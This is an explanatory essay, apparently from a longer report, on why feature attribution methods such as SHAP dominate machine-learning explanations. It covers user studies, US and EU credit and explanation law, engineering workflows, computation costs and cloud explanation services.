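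The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, so that being 38 appeared to raise a person's income sharply. Four of the 11 data scientists noticed something odd. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category under different names. On average, the data scientists identified 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

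Some participants used the charts to explain away results that should have worried them. One saw the jump at 38 and accepted it without knowing the reason, because "the explanation clearly shows it". Others trusted the tools because many people used them. One said a publicly available tool like SHAP "must be doing something right".

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, all of whom had access to a tutorial. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score axis meant in a chart of a single prediction, and another 16.4% gave a partly accurate description. More than half didn't understand the axis at all, and many of those who misunderstood the charts mistook the scores for the model's predictions.

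About half of the participants saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable than people who saw the real charts, which suggests they looked at the content. But they rated the model as no less ready for deployment. Participants with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

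GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users did and found the task less demanding. Since both tools display the contributions of features, the difference must come from the models or the charts, not the type of explanation. Kaur and colleagues didn't test counterfactuals or explanations based on similar cases, so specialists might have misread those just as badly. The study does show that the popularity of feature scores among specialists is poor evidence that specialists understand them.

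### Why the results conflict

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, who carried out a meta-analysis, note that some studies report better decisions with explanations while others report only negligible effects. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* that results remain inconsistent even for explanations with properties widely accepted as human-friendly, such as contrasting one outcome with another.

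How helpful an explanation appears in an experiment depends heavily on how often the AI is right. In Cau and Spano's study, the AI was correct on about 83% of ordinary test cases, but the researchers chose cases for the main session so that it was correct on only five out of eight. Somebody who always followed the AI would have scored about 83% in ordinary use and 62.5% in the experiment. An explanation that only made people agree with the AI more often could look helpful in ordinary use and harmful in the experiment.

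In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) note that studies haven't found consistent benefits from explanations and suggest that explanations can make people rely too much on an AI that is wrong. They examine how people weigh the AI's output against their own intuition, which may come from knowledge of the field or from experience with similar tasks. People with no intuition about a case have little reason to overrule the AI, whatever the explanation contains.

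Expertise also affects which type works best. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared explanations on two tasks: predicting whether a defendant would reoffend and identifying the type of forest in an area. Most people have some intuitions about crime but very few about forests. The study tested whether explanations improved people's understanding of the model, made them aware of its uncertainty and helped them trust it to the right degree. On the forest task, many explanations achieved none of these aims.

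Their later comparison, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2022), provides some of the best support for feature attribution. According to Cau and Spano's summary, when people knew something about the subject, feature contributions for a single prediction met more of the criteria than global importance, similar cases or counterfactuals. This result therefore applies much better to a bank's analysts than to its customers.

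Results for the same type of explanation can reverse between tasks. Cau and Spano describe an experiment on predicting incomes in which feature scores tended to make people rely too much on wrong predictions. In another, on stock trading, similar past cases caused more overreliance than feature scores did when the AI was wrong but highly confident.

How an explanation is presented also affects the results. Röber and colleagues found a significant benefit for counterfactuals only when the counterfactuals gave ranges, and the data scientists read one kind of feature chart better than another. A study that compares "feature attribution" with "counterfactuals" always compares a particular chart with a particular list of changes, so better design could have changed which type performed better.

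Some of the benefit of an explanation may not come from its content. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to identify deceptive texts. Showing them two similar texts improved their accuracy, as did highlighting words according to LIME scores, but highlighting words at random also reliably improved it. Random highlights contain no information about the model's reasoning, so perhaps they made people read more carefully or take the AI's help more seriously. Without the random condition, researchers could easily have attributed the whole improvement to the LIME scores.

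### Whether performance explains the dominance

The most consistent advantage of feature scores is that people find them easy to understand. Participants in both Xuan and colleagues' study and Cau and Spano's rated them as easier than counterfactuals, although the two studies used different displays and subjects. This could well influence a team choosing a dashboard format, particularly if nobody tests how readers use it.

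The evidence that feature scores lead to better decisions is much weaker. Neither Cau and Spano nor Röber and colleagues found that feature scores had a significant advantage over counterfactuals, and the estimates in both studies slightly favoured counterfactuals. These differences are too small and uncertain to justify replacing either type with the other. The studies give a lender a better reason to test an explanation on its own readers, with cases the model gets right and cases it gets wrong, and to record their decisions instead of asking how confident they feel.

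Better performance is also unlikely to explain why feature importance dominates, because early on, firms chose it with very little evidence about which type would work best for their readers. Bhatt and colleagues found it well ahead in interviews before 2020, when few of these comparisons existed. Researchers who developed the alternatives had rarely tested them on people either. Röber and colleagues cite a review that found user evaluations in only 7% of papers proposing counterfactual methods.

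## What the law requires firms to tell people about a decision

The law may explain why feature scores dominate, if better results don't. A firm that must give customers a list of reasons has a practical motive to calculate feature scores, because they convert easily into one. US credit law fits this theory closely, but European law fits it less well. In 2025 the EU's highest court suggested a kind of information much closer to a counterfactual.

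### Principal reasons and key factors

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US law against discrimination in lending, gives refused applicants a right to know why. Its detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. A lender must either state its principal reasons in the refusal notice or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so a lender can't just say that the applicant did not reach its minimum score or refer to its internal policy.

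In its official interpretation of the regulation, the CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but discourages lenders from giving more than four. A lender doesn't have to describe how or why a feature counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". But it can't leave out a feature that was a principal reason, even if the applicant wouldn't see how that feature relates to repayment.

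A lawful notice can therefore list only feature names, with no numbers or targets. The applicant in the toy example might see only "debt payments in relation to income" and "missed payment". She would learn less from this than from her SHAP scores, and much less than from a counterfactual.

Under a second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses someone partly because of a credit bureau's score must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered that person's score, in order of their effect. The limit is four factors, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. Of all the rules discussed here, this one comes closest to requiring a local feature attribution, because ordering the factors requires some measure of how much each one mattered.

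The key factors behind a credit score can differ from the principal reasons for a lender's decision. Suppose a man's credit score is mediocre because his card balances are high, but the lender refuses him because he has just started a new job. His card balances are a key factor, and his length of employment is a principal reason. If the lender listed the key factors as its principal reasons, it would give him a false reason for the refusal.

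### Turning feature scores into a refusal letter

Regulation B lets lenders decide how to choose the reasons they give, but the official interpretation describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems. Both compare the points the applicant received for each feature with an average. One uses the average for applicants who scored at or just above the cut-off, and the other uses the average for all applicants. The features on which the applicant falls furthest below the average become the reasons. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

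Both methods are feature attributions with a baseline. For a traditional scorecard, which adds up separate points for each feature, the shortfalls are exactly the Shapley values measured against the same group. US regulators described these methods decades before SHAP existed, so lenders that adopted SHAP for machine-learning models were continuing an old practice with new software. This is the best evidence that legal rules favour feature scores.

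The two methods can rank the same applicant's reasons differently. In this example, the usual baseline applicant represents the average of all applicants. Someone with an income of 30, a debt ratio of 40 and no missed payments scores exactly 50, so she represents people who only just get a loan. The phrases in the table come from the regulation's sample refusal form.

| Reason on the sample form | Points against the average applicant | Points against a barely approved applicant |
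| --- | --- | --- |
| Excessive obligations in relation to income | −12 | −7 |
| Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others | −10 | −10 |
| Income insufficient for amount of credit requested | −2 | +3 |

If a lender compares a rejected applicant with the average applicant, her debts are the main reason for the rejection. The main reason becomes her missed payment if the lender compares her with someone who barely got a loan, and her income then counts in her favour. A letter based on either comparison would be lawful. A letter with two reasons would cite her debts and the missed payment either way, but a letter with three could include her income only under the first comparison.

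The two methods also assume that each point belongs to a single feature. The official interpretation has no rule for dividing a joint penalty, such as the toy lender's 10 points, which SHAP splits equally. If the lender instead attributed all 10 points to the missed payment, the shortfalls against the average applicant would be 15 for the missed payment and 7 for the debt ratio, and the order would change again.

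A lender whose model has hundreds of features has to make further choices. It calculates a score for each feature, sets aside the ones that helped the applicant, groups the rest under phrases a customer can understand, and prints the phrases with the most negative totals. Suppose the debt ratio scores −10 and three measures of late payment score −4 each. The debt ratio would be the main reason if each feature were listed separately, but grouping the late-payment measures gives them a total of −12 and makes late payment the main reason.

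A lender could produce the same letter by searching for counterfactuals instead of calculating feature scores. The applicant in the toy example would have got her loan without either the missed payment or the excess debt, so the search finds the same two features. The lender would have to report both, because a letter that named only her debt ratio would leave out a principal reason. US law thus favours a list of features but doesn't require a particular method of producing it. Feature scores have the advantage of ranking the features.

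The sample form makes compliance easier still, because proper use of it satisfies the duty to state reasons, according to the copy of the regulation on the website CustomsMobile. The form is a checklist that predates machine learning, and a lender that uses a model may refuse people for reasons that aren't on it. In a circular on lenders that use AI, the CFPB (2023) said they could not tick the nearest phrase if it didn't accurately identify the reason. For example, if a model lowered someone's score because of where she shops, ticking "insufficient income" would be wrong.

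### Federal guidance in 2026

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB concluded that lenders must state the reasons for a decision even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. It added in a footnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check how accurate the approximation is. The bureau withdrew the circular and dozens of other guidance documents on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

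The withdrawal removed a federal interpretation, but the duty remains because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee that the law already requires specific and accurate reasons. It wants regulators to enforce that requirement and reject the argument that complex models make compliance impossible. A lender that can't explain a refusal is in much the same legal position as before 2025, but has less reason to expect the CFPB to pursue it.

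Banks also answer to supervisors, who want to know whether a model works rather than what an applicant has learned about it. The main supervisor of national banks is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). On 17 April 2026, it joined the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in replacing the previous guidance on checking models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdraws the general guidance of 2011 and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models.

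The new guidance covers the testing, validation and monitoring of models and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank for departing from it. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. It therefore covers a credit model built from decision trees but not a language model that reads applications and recommends refusals. Simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them don't count as models, so the toy lender's formula might be exempt from the guidance too, but Regulation B would apply to all three systems.

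Better Markets wants the agencies to reverse the exclusion because it leaves banks to govern their least understood systems themselves. An opinion piece in American Banker makes a similar complaint about agentic AI. The agencies said in April that they would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including the kinds they excluded.

The OCC then addressed AI directly in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework published on 4 November for the examiners who inspect banks. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI of every kind, so the framework also covers ordinary credit models. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, notes that the document isn't legally binding but banks usually follow such guidance closely.

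According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework includes explainability as one of many factors a bank could weigh when deciding how risky a use of AI is. The OCC also acknowledges that opaque systems may make an outcome harder to explain, but maintains that AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations. The summary doesn't mention any OCC preference for feature scores, counterfactuals or another type of explanation.

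Better Markets criticised the framework on 23 November for not addressing models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). The framework doesn't change the law, so applicants still have a right to reasons. The criticism is stronger as a point about enforcement, because the framework gives examiners who rely on it little help in judging whether a bank's stated reasons are accurate.

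The group also finds the OCC inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk, and Morrison Foerster's summary supports this. According to one part of the summary, examiners shouldn't require a bank to define a separate appetite for AI risk, but according to another, the bank's board may establish one. The group's complaint that the framework neglects the responsibility of boards and senior managers seems overstated, since the summary gives them a role, though an optional one.

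### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, rather than a right to reasons for a refusal. It covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on the person. A credit score can itself count as such a decision, as SmarterArticles (2026) points out in the blog essay *The Hollow Explanation*. The Court of Justice held this in the 2023 SCHUFA case, for scores that play a determining role in whether the lender grants credit.

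For years, lawyers disagreed about whether the phrase amounted to a right to an explanation. A dispute over a phone contract in Austria settled the question. A mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked the firm how it had reached that conclusion, it sent her a score showing very good credit standing and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally.

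A court in Vienna had to determine what else the firm had to tell CK, and its expert drew up a minimum list: the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would have received the same value. The value for each factor is close to a feature attribution. The Vienna court also asked the Court of Justice whether CK was entitled to know how much each input had influenced her rating, so the Court of Justice could have made feature attributions a legal requirement across the EU.

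In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and the person must be able to tell which of their data the firm used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A firm must still provide an explanation when its system is complex.

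For profiling like CK's, the judges wrote that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the firm to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. For the toy applicant, "with a debt ratio of 36, we would have approved you" fits that description, but her SHAP score of −12 does not, because it doesn't show whether any change in her debts would have reversed the decision.

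This passage doesn't make counterfactuals compulsory. The judges wrote only that the Vienna court "could" accept such information. The formal ruling at the end of the judgment doesn't mention it and requires only an explanation of the procedure and principles. A single counterfactual might not meet that requirement, because it shows one change that would have led to a different decision but not how the lender combines income, debts and missed payments. A cautious lender could add a few sentences on the main features and how they interact.

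The word "actually" also means that a merely plausible explanation would fail. Dun & Bradstreet's account of equal weighting didn't match the result that had kept CK from getting her contract, and the Court held that the firm must explain the difference if the Vienna court confirms it. A fluent letter written by a language model would be hard to defend if it reversed the direction of a feature's effect, as would a SHAP chart for a model other than the one that made the decision.

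The Court linked the explanation to the person's right to express her point of view and contest the decision. A firm that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the material to a supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. This requirement is another obstacle to example-based explanations, because a lender that wanted to explain its decision using other applicants' files would first have to submit those files to the authority or court.

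### Newer rules on credit, high-risk AI and recommendations

The revised Consumer Credit Directive, one of three other EU laws with their own wording, has applied since 20 November 2026. If a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, consumers can ask for a clear explanation of the processing, including its logic, its risks and its effect on the decision. They can also ask for a person to intervene and review the outcome. SmarterArticles credits the legal scholar Łukasz Górski with noticing that this right has a lower threshold than the GDPR's, because automated processing only has to be "involved". The directive would therefore cover a lender whose loan officer sees a model's score before making the final decision, even where it was doubtful that the GDPR right applied.

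Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a seriously harmful decision about them based on a high-risk AI system. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's "main elements". High-risk uses include recruitment, creditworthiness, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. They do not include fraud detection, so the article would not cover a system like the one OCBC uses to find money mules.

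"Main elements" could mean the features with the largest scores, but it could equally cover things that feature scores leave out, such as a cut-off or the judgement of the employee who confirmed the refusal. The article applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, which limits its importance for lending.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements are in a different chapter, so postponing them would not by itself change the date for Article 86. But it could make the right to an explanation harder to use while firms are still working out which of their systems count as high-risk.

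The European rule closest to requiring a feature ranking is in the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms that recommend content to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. These must include the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. A video site might write that it gives most weight to what a user has watched before, then to what similar users watch, then to how recent a video is. An earlier regulation requires online marketplaces and search engines to provide similar information about their rankings for the benefit of the businesses they list.

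Both rules require a global explanation in words. A platform can comply with a single page that is the same for every user and doesn't explain why a particular video appeared. Average SHAP scores could help the platform's staff write that page, but they could also rely on the engineers' knowledge of what they built the system to reward. These rules may encourage the use of global feature importance, but they don't give platforms a reason to calculate a local attribution for each recommendation.

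### Whether feature scores help someone contest a decision

The Court of Justice tied the explanation to the ability to challenge the decision, and legal and technical researchers have since asked whether the usual explanation methods give people that ability. SmarterArticles describes three sceptical papers from 2026. In a systematic review, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber find that research meant to connect law with explainable AI mostly fails to do so. Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". In the third, three researchers in Germany argue that the most popular explanation methods can't, for mathematical reasons, show whether a decision was wrong.

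It's easy to see why with SHAP, whose scores depend only on the model's outputs, not on whether borrowers repay. Two lenders could both use the toy formula. At one, people with high debts and a missed payment default far more often, which justifies the extra penalty, while at the other, a programmer added the penalty by mistake. The applicant would get the same SHAP scores from both lenders: −12, −10 and −2.

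The counterfactual has the same limitation, because a debt ratio of 36 leads to approval at both lenders. Under the Court's suggestion, CK would learn what to change but not whether the rating firm had judged her fairly. To show that a rule is wrong, she would need evidence about outcomes, such as how many people with her profile had paid their phone bills. The firm holds that evidence, and much of it is other people's personal data.

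However, "fiction" is too strong a word for challenges to the data. If the missed payment is a mistake, a letter that names it shows the applicant exactly which record to dispute, as would a SHAP chart. The FCA's experiment is consistent with this, since information about features helped people slightly when the data was wrong but hindered them when the reasoning was faulty.

US law is better suited to challenging errors in a person's file than to challenging the rule behind a decision. The required list of principal reasons directs people to entries in their files, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act gives them a separate right to dispute those entries. An applicant can use the list without understanding the model, but it gives her little help in challenging a bad rule if her file is correct.

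People who suspect discrimination face a similar problem. A model that never receives an applicant's race can still treat groups differently through features correlated with it, such as postcode, and the letter would then name the postcode. Better Markets argues that regulators often can't detect this kind of discrimination without comparing outcomes across groups. No type of explanation for a single refusal includes that comparison.

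### How much of the dominance the law explains

In the 2026 survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 8.8% of respondents named compliance with regulations as a goal of their explanations, while 58.8% wanted to understand patterns in data, 58.8% to increase trust and 52.9% to debug models. These figures are weak evidence against the law as a cause, because only six of the 34 respondents worked in industry, and academics rarely have to notify anyone of a refusal. Three respondents named compliance, and the survey doesn't show how many of them worked in industry, so the share among industry respondents could be anywhere from zero to half.

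The 2020 interviews are more informative because they describe what organisations used their explanations for. Four of the six listed deployments of feature importance involved no decision about a loan or an insurance policy, so no lender had to give anyone its principal reasons. Even the organisation that explained credit models showed its Shapley values to analysts and loan officers, not to applicants. Legal duties to customers may have influenced some of these choices, but they can't account for most of them.

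British lenders don't have a general duty like the American one to give every refused applicant specific reasons. When the Bank of England surveyed firms in 2024, British lenders were subject to a version of the GDPR's wording about "the logic involved". Feature importance and SHAP were still the most popular methods in the survey. This suggests that firms can settle on feature scores without American legal wording, but the comparison is rough because 18 of the 118 firms were international banks, some of which may have brought methods from the United States.

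The Dun & Bradstreet judgment of February 2025 allows a better test of whether legal wording strongly influences the type of explanation firms choose. If it does, counterfactuals should become more common among EU lenders after the judgment than among US lenders, whose duty to state principal reasons hasn't changed. The British survey didn't ask about counterfactuals by name or separate what customers receive from what engineers use, so a new survey would have to do both.

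US lenders were choosing reasons for refusals by comparing an applicant's points with an average long before anyone applied Shapley values to machine learning. When they moved to more complex models, they needed a method that would still produce ranked reasons, and SHAP did. This is a convincing account of why American consumer lenders use feature scores, but it doesn't explain why an engineer checking a smile detector, who didn't have to write refusal letters, chose the same type of explanation.

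## Why feature attribution became the default in software and teams

Factors inside organisations may explain the choice of feature scores where the law can't. These include who reads the explanations, which models a firm runs, how long an explanation takes to compute, what the available software offers and what colleagues already use.

### One number per feature suits an engineer's work

Bhatt and colleagues found that engineers and data scientists were by far the most common readers of local explanations, which they used mostly to check models before release. Later evidence supports this finding. In the 2026 survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 21 of the 34 users of post-hoc methods intended their explanations for machine-learning researchers and practitioners, 17 for experts in other fields, and 10 for non-experts (respondents could choose more than one group). *Model Explainability*,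 a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes the company's explanation tools as helping modellers, developers and "other internal stakeholders".

These readers often work with tables that have one column per feature, and an attribution adds one number to each column. Suppose a software update makes the toy lender read a blank in the missed-payments column as 9. An applicant with an income of 40, a debt ratio of 30 and a blank for missed payments would drop from 60 points to 15. Her feature scores would be −45 for missed payments and 0 for everything else, so an engineer would know which column to inspect. A counterfactual search might return "two missed payments instead of nine", which is just as helpful, but it might also return "an income of 110", which is equally correct and would lead the engineer to inspect the wrong column.

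Monitoring a model after release produces another table organised by feature. One organisation in the 2020 interviews wanted to compare how far each feature had drifted from the training data with how much the model relied on it. Suppose the average debt ratio among the toy lender's applicants rises from 30 to 34, while the share who apply by phone doubles. The rise in debt ratio lowers the average score by 2 points. The shift to phone applications is larger but has no effect, because the formula ignores how people apply. Feature scores make this comparison easy. However, feature scores calculated for earlier applicants would understate the effect of the drift if it also pushed many people with missed payments past a debt ratio of 40.

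Validators also review features one at a time. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies in fields such as banking, healthcare and transport. In heavily regulated industries, some teams wrote a "model white paper" with auditors early in a project, explaining what each feature meant, how the team built it and why using it posed no legal risk. Feature scores can be added to such a document feature by feature, but a set of similar past borrowers has no obvious place in it. Many of these practitioners named compliance as a main reason for wanting to understand their models, unlike the mostly academic respondents in 2026.

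The way organisations usually judge explanations also favours feature attribution. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations generally treated the judgement of experts in the field as the correct answer, and some had experts review explanations before users saw them. Comparing explanations with expert knowledge was also the most common check in the 2026 survey, chosen by 15 of the 34 respondents. Experts tend to have opinions about which features matter. One data scientist in finance told Hong and colleagues that he starts a project by asking business staff which variables they expect to matter. Their answers are easy to compare with a ranking of the finished model's features, whereas few experts could predict which past customer should influence a decision most.

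This standard favours plausible explanations, which may not be faithful to the model. A credit expert who expects missed payments to matter most would be suspicious of the toy applicant's Shapley values, which correctly rank her debt ratio first. A mismatch with expert expectations can also mean the model has learned a misleading correlation. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations used explanations to help engineers find such problems but hesitated to show the explanations to customers. Relying on expert judgement may therefore have helped keep explanations inside the organisation, where engineers were the main readers.

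Engineers could still have chosen another type of explanation. According to Bhatt and colleagues, they ask whether the most important features make sense, but also whether the most similar cases and the nearest cases with the opposite outcome do. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* shows how similar cases can help diagnose a model that mistakes a bird for a plane. If the most similar training images are all dark silhouettes of planes, the engineers need more silhouettes of birds. If the images are mostly birds, more data may not help, and the model may be too simple. Google warns that feature scores don't always show whether a fault lies in the model or in its data.

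The interviews and the survey show that technical staff are the main readers of explanations. It is reasonable to infer that this led organisations to choose feature scores, because the scores fit their work well.

### How teams use feature rankings

The practitioners in Hong and colleagues' study checked their models by trying cases for which they knew what output to expect, searching for unusual cases and comparing new versions with old ones. When they examined features, they typically ranked them by importance and checked whether the top ones were plausible. They also commonly shared the ranking with colleagues. One consultant said the most important features were usually "rather banal" but explained the model pretty well, while the fifth or sixth was more likely to be something new that the business could influence.

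Scores for single predictions were less established. Many practitioners had tried LIME and SHAP but were generally uneasy about how unstable and hard to understand they were. The data scientist who consulted business staff called LIME "highly volatile" because its results changed with the random seed and the features he used. He got consistent results from SHAP but added that this didn't necessarily make it good enough. Consistency is still useful in a company, because a validator who repeats an analysis and gets a different ranking will want to know why.

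Teams also have to persuade people who don't build models. The same data scientist had given plots to his company's audit, legal, compliance and fair-lending staff, who could use them to inform their own managers. As these groups came to trust his work, they gave his team more freedom to choose its models. A chart of feature scores would suit these readers well, because a lawyer already knows what income and missed payments are. Hong and colleagues don't specify what his plots showed, so this case supports the need for persuasive charts but not the success of feature scores.

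People who use a model's output often want something other than feature importance. At one bank, the representatives who dealt with business customers wanted to grant more loans, so they looked for counterfactuals, explanations that suggested how to turn a refusal into an approval. A data scientist in healthcare had learned from doctors that a ranking of 200 features was no use to them, and that even the top ten were no use if a doctor couldn't act on them. The doctors were asking for something close to counterfactuals. So there was some demand for alternatives inside companies, but it came from people who don't usually build the explanation tools.

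Hong and colleagues used industry contacts to recruit people with experience of explaining models. Their 22 interviews give a detailed account of how such people work but can't show how common each practice is.

### What designers hear from users

Feature scores might also dominate because they answer questions that users ask. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed the 20 IBM designers whose answers helped build the bank of user questions described earlier. The designers listed questions that users of their products asked or might ask, and the researchers counted 170. Questions about why a system produced a particular output came up for every product, and designers often ranked them near the top. Questions about what would change the output ranked low, and the designers mentioned only three.

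This is weaker evidence of a preference for attributions than it seems, because the products were mainly tools for analysts, doctors and other professionals. A doctor who disagrees with a prediction wants to know what led to it, while a refused loan applicant has a much stronger reason to ask how to get a different decision. Designers of professional tools would rarely hear from such applicants.

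Users may also ask few questions about changes because few products provide answers. Liao and colleagues note that commercial products rarely offered counterfactuals, and that people may want a type of explanation more once they know it exists. The designers saw uses for counterfactuals when the researchers raised the idea. One thought supply-chain managers could adjust a recommended plan and see the effect on cost. Another thought chatbot users could learn to phrase requests in a way the chatbot could interpret.

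Even a "why" question doesn't always call for feature scores. Users tended to ask it after a surprising output, when they wanted to know why the system hadn't produced the one they expected. A designer working on a tool for managing sales inventory said LIME might attribute a prediction of poor sales to a garment's boot cut. That prompted her to ask whether a skinny cut would have made a difference, which only a counterfactual could answer.

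Which explanations suit users also depends on how their profession already reasons. Another designer's users analysed natural resources and relied heavily on analogies, so they found similar past cases very useful. Lenders had worked with points for each feature long before machine learning, so SHAP scores probably felt just as natural to credit analysts.

### Tree models and the cost of computing

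Financial firms have a further reason to use attributions, because many of their models are built from decision trees. Gradient boosting, which usually combines decision trees, made up 32% of AI uses in the Bank of England's 2024 survey, and random forests and decision trees were the most common types after transformers. Tree SHAP is fast and exact for such models, whereas influence functions and some counterfactual searches don't work on them directly.

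A rough count of steps shows how much less computation Tree SHAP needs than the other methods in the table, which run the model many times. Suppose a lender's model has 60 features and 500 trees. Each tree has up to 64 end points and applies at most 6 tests to an applicant's data, so scoring one person takes up to 3,000 steps. By the formula given earlier, Tree SHAP needs 500 × 64 × 36, or about 1.2 million, steps to explain that score. The table's last column assumes a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

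| Task | Steps for one applicant | Time for a million applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring | 3,000 | 3 seconds |
| Tree SHAP | 1.2 million | 19 minutes |
| Kernel SHAP with 2,000 feature combinations and one baseline applicant | 6 million | 1.7 hours |
| Counterfactual search with 100 candidates and 50 rounds of improvement | 15 million | 4.2 hours |
| Kernel SHAP with 2,000 feature combinations and 100 baseline applicants | 600 million | 7 days |

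These running times are estimates for an invented model, not measurements. Real programs differ in how much work each step involves, and a search that must satisfy many constraints could take far more rounds. But the table shows why the size of the task matters. An analyst who wants a ranking averaged over a million customers would strongly prefer Tree SHAP. A lender explaining one refusal could use any of these methods, since even the slowest would take less than a second.

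Computation time therefore explains Tree SHAP's popularity among attribution methods better than it explains why attributions are more widely used than counterfactuals. The organisation with the Medicare project did have to replace a slow search algorithm. But Bhatt and colleagues also describe the difficulty of deciding what makes a counterfactual plausible and useful, which faster computers wouldn't remove. They report that approximate answers may be good enough in practice.

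The case is much clearer for influence functions, which the insurer in the 2020 interviews found too slow. In the 2026 survey, 10 of the 34 respondents had trouble with computing resources or data, but the published answers don't show which type of explanation caused the trouble.

Tree models can't fully explain why feature scores were popular, because the scores were also popular where nobody used trees. The smile detector was a neural network, and engineers at another organisation scored the words in users' posts. The British survey counts explanation methods by firm, so it can't be used to work out how many gradient-boosting models came with SHAP scores.

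### What the cloud services offer

Many firms build their models with a cloud provider's software, which makes some explanations much easier to get than others. Google's service, Vertex Explainable AI, offers feature scores for models of every type, whether they work with tables, images or text. It can explain a prediction with similar examples only if the model was built with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, and can turn each input into a list of numbers for comparison. That excludes tree models and anything built with XGBoost, a popular library for gradient boosting, so a bank that uses such a model can get feature scores from the service but not similar past cases.

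Google's teaching material has the same emphasis. Of the nine sample notebooks in its introduction to the service, eight demonstrate feature scores and one demonstrates similar examples. The service doesn't offer counterfactuals. Customers have to request feature scores, but doing so is easy. If they let Google's software automatically train a model on a table, they can turn on an option that ranks the features for the whole model and scores them for each prediction.

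Amazon's equivalent, SageMaker Clarify, calculates feature attributions and measures of bias, according to AWS's *Fairness, model explainability and bias detection with SageMaker Clarify*. Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard offers a wider choice, which includes model interpretation, counterfactual analysis, error analysis and estimates of cause and effect.

Google and Amazon are now withdrawing from this business. Google Cloud stopped adding features to Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March 2026 and will shut it down a year later. It suggests free libraries such as SHAP and LIME instead. Amazon closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026, though existing customers can keep using it. AWS's *Clarify availability change* lists SHAP among the replacements.

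Both companies direct customers to other feature-attribution tools, so these withdrawals don't mean that the method is in decline. If anything, the choice of explanations narrows, because Google's customers will lose the built-in option of similar examples, and neither of the two libraries Google names is designed to provide them. Neither company gives a commercial reason in its notices. Customers may have rarely used the services or preferred the free libraries.

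Microsoft has also changed its tools, but in the other direction. In *AutoML "View Explanations" No Longer Showing Charts in Azure Machine Learning Studio*, Smith (2025) asked on a support forum why the explanation charts for automatically trained models had disappeared. A Microsoft moderator replied that the company had withdrawn the feature that month and told users to switch to the Responsible AI dashboard. Customers who only wanted the old charts would now find counterfactuals alongside them in the dashboard.

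Cloud services probably did not make feature importance dominant. Amazon launched Clarify in December 2020, after Bhatt and colleagues had found feature importance well ahead of other types of explanation. It seems more likely that providers built what their customers were using.

Free libraries may have had an earlier influence. Bhatt and colleagues judged approximate Shapley methods "simple to deploy". They were less positive about the free counterfactual software of the time, which worked only with certain types of model or needed access to a model's inner workings. So a team with an unusual model could get feature scores from an existing library but might have had to write its own counterfactual search, as the organisation with the Medicare project was doing.

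That gap has narrowed. DiCE is free, and Microsoft includes counterfactuals in its dashboard. Yet feature attribution was well ahead of counterfactuals in the 2026 survey. People can take years to change what they do after software improves, so the earlier lack of tools may still have some effect, but it can't easily explain why the lead remains so large.

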